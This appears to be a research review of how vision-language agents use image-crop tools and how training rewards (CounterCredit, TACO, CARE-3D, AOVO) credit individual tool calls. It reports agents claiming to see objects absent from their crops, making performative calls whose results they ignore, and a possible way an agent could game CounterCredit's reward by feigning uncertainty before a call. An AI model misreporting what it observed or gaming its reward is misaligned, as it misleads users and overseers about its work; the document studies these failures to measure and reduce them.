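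On the glove question, by contrast, Mini-o3 detected that the glove was missing from the crop and tried another region. Across the benchmark, its calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1 per question, and most runs reached the limit without an answer, which counts as wrong.

Wang and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of evidence by repeating the test and making the agent answer when it reached its call limit. Mini-o3's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 36.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 30.4% to 73.0%. Running out of calls therefore explains most of the drop in accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B but only a fifth of it for Mini-o3.

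Even with forced answers, the random-crop test overstates how much the agents gain from their crops. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% with no tools, 11 points more than with random crops and a forced answer, and the gap for Mini-o3 was 46 points. An agent that only lost its evidence should do about as well as one without tools, so most of the remaining fall must come from wrong crops confusing the agents. Qwen3-VL-8B also did much better with black images (61.8%) than with random crops. In one example, it treated the black image as a technical fault and went back to the original picture.

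The test is good at detecting agents that ignore their crops, but the size of a fall is a poor measure of how useful the crops were.

### Visual evidence gain

Wang and colleagues also replaced one crop at a time, without changing anything the agent had written before it. They then inserted the marker that opens the final answer and read the probabilities the model gave to each option. The gap is the probability of the right option minus that of the most likely wrong one:

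visual evidence gain = gap after the real crop − gap after a random crop

Suppose the glove is rubber. Before the call, the model gives "rubber" a probability of 0.55 and "leather" 0.30, so the gap is 0.25. After the real crop, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, a gap of 0.85. After a random crop, they are 0.65 and 0.25, a gap of 0.40. The real crop raises the gap by 0.60 and the random crop raises it by 0.15, so the visual evidence gain is the difference, 0.45. In the experiments, each value is an average over three random crops.

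| Agent | Rise after real crop | Rise after random crop | Visual evidence gain | Calls with almost no effect | Calls made when already sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% | 37% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% | 64% |

"Almost no effect" means a gain between −0.01 and +0.01, and "already sure" means a gap above 0.95 before the call.

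DeepEyes's confidence in the right answer rose sharply after zooming, but 87% of that rise also occurred with an irrelevant crop. High confidence before the call doesn't explain this, because about 74% of calls had almost no effect even when confidence was not already high. By contrast, Qwen3-VL-8B made most of its ineffective calls when its confidence in the right answer was already high. When it was not, the average gain was 0.55.

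Mini-o3's average is nearly as low as DeepEyes's for another reason. Its first call had an average gain of 0.104, but the average for the fourth and later calls was 0.011, and a fifth of those later calls clearly pushed the model away from the right answer.

### Four groups of runs

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort runs into four groups:

- No call: the agent answers without zooming.
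- Calling without looking: the agent was already sure before its first call, or no crop had a gain of at least 0.01.
- Looking without planning: at least one crop helped, but the agent kept calling after it had become sure, or used all 12 calls.
- Calibrated: all other runs.

A group's contribution is its share of the runs multiplied by how much having tools changes accuracy within that group. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 20.9% of runs were calibrated and tools raised accuracy on those questions by 36.2 points, so this group contributed 7.6 points. The table gives each group's share, with its contribution in brackets.

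| Agent | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain from tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 7.9% (+0.5) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 4.2% (−0.9) | 24.1% (+3.5) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 3.1% (−0.1) | 20.9% (+7.6) | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 9.9% (+0.6) | 45.0% (+3.3) | +5.5 |

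Where there is a gain, most of it comes from the calibrated runs. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on 800 questions from HR-Bench-4K, another test of detail in large images. The pattern also held with other thresholds, except at one lenient setting for Mini-o3.

Part of this result follows from the definitions, though. A crop has a positive gain only if it moves the model towards the right answer, so the sorting rule selects runs in which the crop helped. The rule also misclassifies some runs in which a crop strongly misled the agent. Such a crop has a negative gain, so unless another crop helped, the run counts as "calling without looking" even though the agent did look. These runs do exist, since the best crop in a run had an average gain of −0.43 among Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers.

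The label fits many of the runs. In about 58% of the runs in that group, the agent stated its eventual answer in its reasoning before the first tool call, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs.

### Does rewarding only the answer cause this?

Wang and colleagues suggest that outcome-only training produces both faults, since it rewards useful and useless calls alike. They present this as a hypothesis, because testing it would require training runs that differ only in the reward. DeepEyes and Mini-o3 were trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, yet they use their crops very differently. If both were trained with outcome rewards, something else must explain the difference.

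In November 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, proposed that the training questions cause the problem. They repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model as it progressed. Its accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Over the same period, when they gave it crops that didn't contain the object in question, the rate at which it claimed to see the object rose from 51.7% to 100%. If the model can answer a question from the whole picture, it can ignore the crop and still earn the reward. *FaithEyes* (2026) also reports that many crops miss the target while the call still earns full credit.

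Zhao and colleagues then trained their own agent, FaithTWI, on questions that the current model answered better when it was given the right crop. They rewarded correct answers and formatting, with a small bonus for answering without tools when the model could do so reliably. No reward depended on what the agent wrote about a crop. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 1,000 example runs, some of which showed an agent noticing that its first zoom had missed.

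| Agent | Claims to see an absent object | Denies seeing a visible one | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% | 50.0% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% | 55.2% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% | 94.5% |
| FaithTWI without question selection or bonus | 7.4% | 8.9% | 91.9% |
| FaithTWI without the example runs | 96.3% | 0.0% | 51.9% |

CodeV's training rewards it for zooming into the right region, but the model usually denies seeing what is there. Choosing where to look is evidently a different skill from interpreting the zoomed image.

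These results count against the simplest form of both explanations. FaithTWI learned to report its crops accurately without any reward for doing so, so outcome rewards don't always produce the failure. But the carefully chosen questions didn't prevent it on their own, since the version without example runs was as bad as DeepEyes. The example runs seem to have mattered most, but they also taught the statements that this test measures, so the test alone can't show that FaithTWI's answers depend on its crops. Its higher accuracy with tools is better evidence of that. On HR-Bench-8K, which has even larger images, it scored 77.3% with tools and 71.5% without.

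### Gains in the model and gains through the tool

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, had examined the same question in February. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 15,000 questions, using GRPO and rewarding only correct answers. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had previous training with a zoom tool. Over 1,600 updates, they tested each model every 80 updates on six benchmarks, with and without the tool.

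| Model | No tool, before | No tool, after | With tool, before | With tool, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4% | 63.4% | 41.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0% | 69.3% | 61.2% | 74.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL improved by 23.4 points with the tool and by 15.0 points without it. That leaves 8.4 points for better handling of the tool, most of which only offset the harm the tool did at the start. Qwen3-VL improved more without the tool than with it, so its advantage from zooming shrank from 8.3 points to 4.9.

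Ma and colleagues put the tool's share of the total change at 30% for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. Their measure ignores the direction of change, and the 22% reflects a shrinking advantage from the tool. When they trained the same models without the zoom tool, final accuracy without tools was within a point of what it was after training with the tool, so the models didn't need to practise zooming to get better at seeing.

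Training mainly made the tool less harmful. When Qwen2.5-VL used the zoom tool on a question it could answer without it, it got the question wrong 39.8% of the time at first and 4.4% by the end of training. The share of calls that corrected a wrong answer rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%. For Qwen3-VL, the share of harmful calls fell from 15.7% to 6.8%, and the share that corrected a wrong answer fell from 41.1% to 36.6%. The questions a model still gets wrong late in training are harder, which probably hides some improvement in the correction rates.

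Most of the rescues were genuine. Human reviewers and Gemini 3 Pro agreed that the crop had helped in 52 of Qwen2.5-VL's 82 rescued answers and 174 of Qwen3-VL's 187. The trained Qwen2.5-VL also zoomed too little on some questions. Reviewers examined a sample of 100 persistent failures in which it made no call and judged that it should have used the zoom tool in 82 of them.

Ma and colleagues then added 0.1 to the reward for right answers that used the tool. With Qwen2.5-VL, the bonus increased both the number of wrong answers that zooming corrected and the number of right answers that it made wrong, because the model zoomed more often on all kinds of question. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL.

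### Calls that confirm what the model already knew

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, asked which problems an agent can solve only with its tools. They studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that write and run code, on 15 benchmarks covering photographs, text recognition, charts and mathematics. For comparison, they ran each agent with a prompt that forbade code and trained a separate model on DeepEyesV2's source data with all the tool calls removed.

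Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, at least one of the two alternatives also solved 93.2%. For Thyme the figure was 96.0%. On questions where the agents called a tool, Guo and colleagues compared the answers with those the same agent gave when it couldn't:

| Result on questions with a tool call | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
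| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Tools corrected almost exactly as many answers as they made wrong. A judge model labeled DeepEyesV2's tool calls, and people checked its labels on a random 40% of the runs. Most calls on text recognition (63.6%) and charts (56.6%) merely confirmed the agent's earlier reasoning, and 63.7% of calls on photographs failed or contributed nothing. Even among questions where the judge labeled a call as supplying new and useful information, the agent could solve 59.7% without tools.

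Tools have some real benefits that the averages don't show. On TreeBench, a test of visual reasoning about photographs, DeepEyesV2's accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.1% when it couldn't use tools, a drop of about three times the sampling error. On MathVision, by contrast, both alternatives failed on 25.7% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, but its total score was almost the same without them (28.5% against 28.4%). DeepEyesV2 probably solves many of those problems on some attempts but not others.

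Guo and colleagues also kept the code that DeepEyesV2 wrote but deleted the output before the model answered. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 87.1%. With no tools, it was 83.3%. Writing the code seems to have helped the model even when it never saw the output, so a benefit from calling tools doesn't always come from seeing their results.

### How far the audits reach

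The probe behind visual evidence gain prompts the agent to answer when it might otherwise have continued reasoning or zoomed again. It therefore measures a change in the model's immediate preference, which may not last until the final answer. This limitation matters little for DeepEyes, because replacing its crops in complete runs didn't change its accuracy either.

A random replacement crop can bias the comparison. It may happen to show the target, which would make the real crop look less useful, or confuse the agent, which would make the real crop look more useful.

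More importantly, a crop without the target doesn't contradict the agent's answer. As in the tests behind ToolGate, the agent may be using the crop to check its answer even if the answer doesn't change. A clear view of a leather glove might have changed it. Testing this would require editing the object inside the crop. DeepEyes is unlikely to check its answers this carefully, since it reported that the target was visible in 98.0% of plain black images.

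All the audited agents are small open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones may behave differently. *Choosing What to Observe* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models choose which parts of a form to read. One field shows which of two price tables applies. With two reads left, the agent should start with that field, but with one left it should go straight to a table. None of five open models changed its choice in this way in any of 40 pairs of cases, while GPT-5 mini did so in all 48 of its pairs when it could see the form. The open models had to choose without reasoning first, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the failures of small models apply to all agents.

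### What a gain in accuracy can show

Developers usually compare a trained agent with its base model, but a higher score doesn't show that the agent bases its answers on what it sees in its crops. Guo and colleagues list DeepEyes at 85.6% on V* and its base model at 78.5%. That improvement may well be real, but in Wang and colleagues' audit, DeepEyes scored 83.3% both with and without the tool, and 83.8% with random crops.

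A better comparison is to run the same trained agent with its tools, without them, and with swapped observations. Higher accuracy with tools than without shows that access to them helps, though the benefit may come from the prompt or from writing the call. A drop with swapped observations shows that the agent reacts to what it observes, though some of the drop may come from confusion. Qwen3-VL-8B shows both effects and has a clear visual evidence gain, so at least some of its 6.9-point advantage probably comes from its crops. But the benefit is concentrated in about a fifth of its runs, and its overall score doesn't show which ones.

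## CounterCredit: paying only for looks that were needed and used

CounterCredit, from *When Should a VLM Look?* (September 2026), uses the audits' swap test during training. For each crop in a successful run, the trainer checks whether the agent did better than it would have by answering immediately or by using random pieces of the same picture. It rewards crops that pass both tests and applies a small penalty to all others.

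### Three continuations from the same point

The trainer goes back to the moment before a crop and keeps everything the agent had written by then. It compares three ways of continuing:

1. Answer now: the agent answers without the crop.
2. Real crop: the agent makes the call, sees the crop it actually received, and answers.
3. Random patches: the agent makes the same call but sees a random patch of the same size from the same picture. The trainer averages the scores for three such patches.

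The score is the probability that the model gives to the right option, as a share of the total for all the options. The trainer reads it from the model directly, so the agent doesn't have to write anything new. Two differences follow:

decision value = score with the real crop − score when answering now

evidence value = score with the real crop − average score with random patches

Suppose a question asks for the colour of a distant kite. The right colour scores 0.55 when the agent answers without a crop, 0.90 with the real crop and 0.60 with random patches instead. The decision value is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and the evidence value is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The call's credit is the smaller of the two, 0.30.

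Taking the smaller value means comparing the real crop with whichever alternative did better. This is a sensible precaution because either comparison can overstate the crop's usefulness. The audits showed that random patches can confuse an agent, which makes the real crop look better by comparison. The answer-now score may be too low because the trainer interrupts the agent just after it has decided to look more closely.

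Peng, Liu and colleagues, who developed the method, sort calls into four kinds and give an example of each from V*:

| Kind of call | Answer now | Random patches | Real crop | Decision value | Evidence value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real: needed and used | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Performative: needed, not used | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Unnecessary: used, not needed | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
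| Waste: neither | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.18 | −0.78 | −0.39 |

In the performative call, seeing any image seems to have made the agent commit to its answer. In the unnecessary call, the agent already knew that a shovel was blue. In the wasted call, the question was about a man in green shorts near a boat. The crop showed the boat without him, and the agent abandoned its correct answer.

### Payment and rent

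A call passes if its credit is above 0.05 and the run's final answer is right. It then earns:

payment = 0.5 × (credit − 0.05)

The kite call earns 0.125. Every other call loses 0.05 in rent, as does every call in a wrong run. In one run, the agent can make at most six calls, and the rewards for them can total at most 0.7. The table applies these rules to five invented runs.

| Run | Answer | Calls | Reward |
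| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | right | the kite call | 1.125 |
| B | right | the kite call and two idle calls | 1.025 |
| C | right | six idle calls | 0.70 |
| D | wrong | none | 0 |
| E | wrong | six | −0.30 |

Six idle calls lower the score by only 0.30, so the worst correct run still scores 0.70 more than the best wrong one. A flat penalty per call guarantees this ordering only if it is small enough for the maximum number of calls.

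The threshold of 0.05 makes it unlikely that a call earns credit by chance. Before training, Peng and colleagues scored random patches as if they were real crops on 500 questions, and fewer than 3% passed at this threshold. One call can earn at most 0.475, so with the rent subtracted, a worthless call loses reward on average as long as fewer than 9.5% of such calls pass. For questions without answer options, the score is the average log-probability per token of the reference answer, and the threshold is 0.44.

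The trainer then normalizes the outcome as GRPO does, but only subtracts the group's average from the price (payments minus rent):

advantage = (outcome − mean outcome) / standard deviation of outcomes + (price − mean price)

This keeps a small penalty from having a large effect on training, as it would under ordinary GRPO. If all eight runs in a group are right, four with one idle call and four with two, their advantages are +0.025 and −0.025 instead of about +1 and −1. (To avoid dividing by zero, the trainer uses a standard deviation of at least 0.15.) If every run in a group is wrong, the penalty has no effect, and the agent learns nothing from that group.

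CounterCredit tests each call separately but adds the results into one penalty per run, so every token in the run gets the same advantage. If three of eight runs are correct, a correct run gets an advantage of about +1.2 before the penalty, and an extra idle call lowers this by less than 0.05, so training still reinforces the idle call. The method can only discourage such calls gradually, by comparing runs that contain more of them with runs that contain fewer.

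### Results against an outcome reward

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,960 example runs from Mini-o3, one of the agents in the audits, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on 16,000 questions. After fine-tuning, only 10% to 12% of the model's tool calls were both needed and used, and the researchers call the rest spurious.

They also checked which of these calls various rewards would credit. An outcome reward credits every call in a run that ends in a correct answer. On V*, 12.8% of the calls it credited were both needed and used, barely more than the 11.8% among all calls. For a reward based on GPT-4o's judgment of whether each crop was relevant, the figure was 21.0%. The outcome-reward result is the most direct measurement of how little such a reward reveals about individual calls, although it comes from a single model.

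The table compares the fine-tuned model with two versions that differ only in their reward for reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Fine-tuned | Outcome reward | CounterCredit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V* | 71.7% | 80.1% | 89.5% |
| HR-Bench-4K | 70.4% | 73.9% | 80.2% |
| HR-Bench-8K | 61.6% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 65.0% | 68.9% | 76.1% |
| Calls per question, V* | 2.68 | 1.84 | 1.78 |
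| Spurious calls, V* | 88.2% | 82.1% | 31.4% |

CounterCredit scores 6.3 to 9.4 points higher than the outcome-only version on the three high-resolution benchmarks. On V*, the smallest of them, the gain is about 2.6 times its sampling error. Luck in training is also unlikely to explain the gains, because three CounterCredit runs each averaged between 75.6% and 76.4% over the seven benchmarks, though the outcome-only version was run only once.

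The two agents made almost the same number of calls, so the difference must come from which calls they made and how they used the results. On V*, the outcome-only agent made about 0.33 calls per question that were needed and used, while the CounterCredit agent made 1.22. On the HR-Bench tests, 35.1% and 36.3% of the CounterCredit agent's calls were spurious.

The outcome-only version is a weak baseline, however. Mini-o3 was also trained with an outcome reward, and it scored 87.4%, 78.0% and 73.4% on the same three benchmarks. CounterCredit's lead over Mini-o3 is only 2 to 3 points, which amounts to four questions on V*. Mini-o3 made more calls and had a different training setup, so the comparison with the outcome-only version is the better test of the reward. But CounterCredit might gain less over a stronger outcome-only recipe.

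CounterCredit training took 1.28 times as long as ordinary GRPO. The finished agent needs no extra computation, because the three-way comparison happens only in training. With a stronger base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the seven-benchmark average rose from 75.4% to 80.8%. Peng and colleagues did not also train that model with only an outcome reward, so it's unclear how much of the rise is due to CounterCredit.

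### Removing parts of the reward

| Version | Average accuracy | Calls, V* | Spurious calls, V* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterCredit | 76.1% | 1.78 | 31.4% |
| Evidence value only | 69.4% | 1.46 | 71.3% |
| Decision value only | 71.3% | 1.65 | 65.0% |
| Rent without payments | 70.0% | 1.35 | 62.2% |
| Payments without rent | 73.1% | 2.70 | 48.7% |
| Outcome and price normalised together | 64.5% | 0.78 | 62.5% |

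Rent alone made the agent look less often but raised its accuracy by only 1.1 points over the outcome reward. Payments alone, which reward good calls, raised it by 4.2 points.

Normalising the outcome reward and the penalty for looking together gave worse results than no reinforcement learning at all. The agent almost stopped looking, which would be expected if normalisation turned a tiny penalty into a strong push against looking in groups where every run was right. That version also lacked the minimum standard deviation, so joint normalisation may not explain the whole difference.

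The benefit of combining the two values is surprisingly large. Before reinforcement learning, 57% to 85% of the needed calls were also used, so a reward based on the decision value alone would mostly have rewarded the right calls. Yet training with that reward achieved only a third of the full gain. Each version was trained only once, and this result in particular is worth replicating.

CounterCredit is less sensitive to its settings than STAMP is. When Peng and colleagues halved or doubled the payment rate, or changed the rent to 0.02 or 0.1, accuracy on V* stayed between 86.4% and 88.0%. The published settings did best, but all the alternatives clearly beat the outcome reward.

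### Checking the agent with other measures

The fall in spurious calls is weaker evidence than it looks, because the spurious-call rate is calculated from the same two values as the reward, and training usually raises the reward. The gain in accuracy doesn't have this problem, and Peng and colleagues ran several other checks.

They stopped each agent at its first call on V* and made it answer without the crop, with a random patch, or with the real crop:

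| What the agent saw | Fine-tuned | Outcome reward | CounterCredit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No crop | 75.4% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Random patch | 73.8% | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| Real crop | 75.4% | 76.4% | 85.3% |
| Full run, for comparison | 71.7% | 80.1% | 89.5% |

The three agents were almost equally accurate before they received the real crop. Receiving it raised the CounterCredit agent's accuracy by 6.8 points but did not improve the other two. By contrast, Ma and colleagues' outcome-trained models improved mostly in ways that didn't depend on the tool. The check on the three agents is not fully independent because it repeats the comparison used in training, with accuracy in place of probability.

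For a more independent check, Peng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra, which played no part in training, to score the right answer with each agent's real crops and with random patches. The CounterCredit agent had the smallest share of crops that did no better than random patches. This shows that its crops contain useful evidence, but not that the agent used them.

The gain was largest on the third of V* questions with the smallest targets, where zooming should matter most. Accuracy there was 82.5%, compared with 66.7% for the outcome-only agent, a difference of ten questions. The gains were 3.1 points for medium targets and 9.4 for the largest, so target size doesn't fully explain them.

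Peng and colleagues don't report the full audit from the previous section, in which every crop is random and the agent continues to its own final answer. That audit would show whether the agent's dependence on real crops lasts through a whole run.

An agent might also learn to game the comparison by writing reasoning before the call that makes it less sure of the answer. The scores for answering now and for random patches would both fall, so the real crop would seem to add more. Writing the answer in its reasoning before the call doesn't help, because this raises all three scores. There is no sign of such gaming so far, since the CounterCredit agent was slightly more accurate without the crop than the outcome-only agent. Peng and colleagues leave open whether longer training would teach an agent to adapt to the test.

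### What the method can't yet score

CounterCredit needs a known answer for each training question, and it works only for crops. A crop can be replaced with a random patch, but search results, recognised text and calculator outputs have no equally obvious substitute.

The trainer also scores each crop immediately. If one crop finds a sign and the next makes it readable, the first may not raise the score, in which case the trainer deducts rent for it. ECA avoids this by giving an early search part of the credit for later progress. CounterCredit could do something similar, but Peng and colleagues leave to future work the handling of evidence that builds up over several calls.

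The penalty on unnecessary calls also discourages agents from confirming their answers. In one test, Peng and colleagues replaced the crops that seven other agents had received with random patches. The agent's answer changed 17.1% of the time for unnecessary calls, compared with 2.0% for wasted calls. Some of these agents were evidently using crops to check answers they already had. Such checks may be worthwhile when a mistake would be serious or the pictures differ from those in training, but nobody has tested this.

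### Related signals: IGPO, TACO and CARE-3D

Other methods make only part of this comparison. Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization (IGPO), a method for search agents, rewards each turn except the last for the change in the model's probability of the right answer. The last turn gets the outcome reward (*A²TGPO*, 2026). *CIGPO* (2026) adapts IGPO to agents that select passages from local documents, and *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same change in probability to decide which unfinished runs to continue.

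IGPO's before-and-after comparison is close to the decision value. But it would also reward a call if getting any result, even an irrelevant one, made the model more confident, as happened with DeepEyes in the audits.

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers instead of probabilities. Its agent writes code to crop or otherwise process a picture. During training, the agent answers just before it uses the tool, and again after it has seen the results and reasoned about them. Each answer scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The second score minus the first is therefore +2 if the call turned a wrong answer into a right one, −2 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

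TACO also uses this difference to decide which parts of the run get the credit or blame for the final answer:

- If the tool rescued the answer, the whole run gets the credit.
- If the tool spoiled it, only the call and the later reasoning get the blame.
- If the answer was right both times, only the reasoning before the call gets the credit.
- If it was wrong both times, the call and later reasoning are exempt from the blame.

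TACO handles credit within a run better than CounterCredit does, though it treats several calls as one block. Its comparison can't show whether the picture itself mattered. When Peng and colleagues applied that comparison to their fine-tuned model's calls on V*, 19.4% of the rewards went to performative calls.

Feng and colleagues' results for TACO are at least as good as CounterCredit's. They trained the same base model and report 89.6% on V*, 83.8% on HR-Bench-4K and 81.6% on HR-Bench-8K. Peng and colleagues' version of TACO scored much lower (85.1%, 76.2% and 72.0%), but they had no published TACO model to test, so they trained their own with only a TACO-style reward. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that CounterCredit beats the complete method. Feng and colleagues' results don't show how much TACO's credit rule contributed either, because they used different tools, example runs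 and training questions from Peng and colleagues and report no benchmark scores for plain GRPO.

*CARE-3D* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures something closer to the evidence value. Its agent answers questions about a 3D scene from a given viewpoint. The agent makes one call, which may return a list of objects, their coordinates, their direction and distance from the viewer, or a picture. The trainer computes the log-probability of the right answer twice, once with the real result and once with a fixed placeholder in its place, and compares the two. The method also uses tool coverage, which makes the agent try the tools it has used least for each question.

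On MSQA, a set of questions about 3D scenes, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.6 with a reward for answers and format. Adding evidence credit alone raised this to 63.2, tool coverage alone to 64.7, and both together to 65.7. Most of the gain on MSQA therefore came from trying more tools. Evidence credit mattered more on a second benchmark, Beacon3D. On its strict measure, which requires every question about an object to be answered correctly, evidence credit raised the score from 22.9 to 25.4, while coverage alone raised it to 23.7.

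The choice of substitute strongly affects the score. When Hu and colleagues used random tokens instead of the placeholder, the MSQA score was 62.2, below the 64.7 achieved with tool coverage and no evidence credit. When they used another tool's output, it fell to 21.2. Extending CounterCredit to text tools may therefore take more than finding another substitute for the result.

Hu and colleagues also ran a type of test that the visual audits lacked. They edited the relevant part of a tool result so that the correct answer changed, then checked whether the agent gave the new answer. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 43.4%, while CARE-3D's fell only from 56.8% to 55.9%. This is good evidence that the trained agent follows what its tools return. Evidence credit may not be the cause of this behavior, because they don't report the test for the version trained with only answer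 and format rewards.

Computing all these rewards requires the right answer. *InfoPO* (2026), a method for agents that talk with users, instead compares the probability of the agent's actual next action with and without the feedback it received. This can measure the feedback's influence without an answer key, but that influence may be harmful, so InfoPO combines this signal with the outcome reward.

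### Choosing better questions instead

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, argue against rewarding tool calls at all, because such rewards can teach an agent to call its tools almost always or almost never. Their alternative, AOVO, rewards only the final answer and trains on questions where looking changes whether that answer is right, so the reward should teach the agent when to look.

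To find these questions, they take a point in the model's own reasoning and generate four continuations without a tool result and four with each tool's result. They then sort the questions:

- Repairable: at least one tool raises the success rate by 50 points or more.
- Harmful: no tool does, and the result of the tool the model chose lowers it by at least 50 points.
- Saturated: the model succeeds almost every time, with or without tools.
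- Hard: it fails almost every time.
- Reasoning-dominated: the answers vary, but the tools make little difference.

Reinforcement learning starts with a mix of 50% repairable, 25% harmful, 15% hard and 10% reasoning-dominated questions. The agent learns when not to look from the harmful questions. Every 100 steps, the trainer repeats the comparison on recent runs and shifts the mix towards the types of question where tool results still matter. This adds less than 4% to the computation spent on generating runs.

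| Benchmark | Plain GRPO | AOVO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V* | 81.5% | 84.3% |
| HR-Bench-4K | 73.8% | 77.0% |
| HR-Bench-8K | 71.4% | 74.9% |
| Average of six perception tests | 78.8% | 82.6% |

Each average comes from three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.6 points for GRPO and 0.2 for AOVO, so the gain is much larger than the variation between runs. With a fixed mix of questions, the average was 80.6%, so adjusting the mix provided about half the gain. AOVO also works with text recognition and chart reading, but CounterCredit has no substitute result for these.

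AOVO's lead may be partly due to plain GRPO getting worse late in training. GRPO's training accuracy peaked at 66% around step 400 and fell to 52% by step 600, while AOVO's rose steadily to 77%. An earlier GRPO checkpoint might have narrowed the gap on the benchmarks, although avoiding such a collapse is a real advantage of AOVO.

The choice of training questions can also cause the problems that Cui and colleagues attribute to rewards. When they gave repairable questions four times their usual weight at the start of reinforcement learning, making them about 80% of the mix, the agent called a tool on 98.1% of test questions. When they did the same with harmful questions, making them about 57% of the mix, it called a tool on only 6.9%. Halving or doubling the weight of one type changed accuracy by at most 2 points, so the mix needs to be only roughly right.

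Cui and colleagues' results show that a good choice of training questions can improve tool use without any reward for calls. They don't show that this approach works better than CounterCredit, which Cui and colleagues cite but don't test. CounterCredit scores higher on all three benchmarks the two papers share, and has larger gains over its own outcome-only version. But neither comparison is fair, because the agents had different tools and AOVO learned mostly from everyday photographs, tables and documents instead of questions about tiny details.

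Choosing questions carefully may not be enough by itself, since FaithTWI also needed example runs. AOVO uses example runs too, built from the model's own reasoning. When Cui and colleagues removed the repairable cases from these runs, the agent used its tools on only 3.8% of questions, and most of the gain over plain GRPO disappeared.

The two approaches could work together, since both compare what happens with and without a look. A trainer could choose questions as AOVO does and then reward individual crops as CounterCredit does. Training with and without those rewards on the same selected questions would show whether they improve on question selection alone, but nobody has published that experiment.
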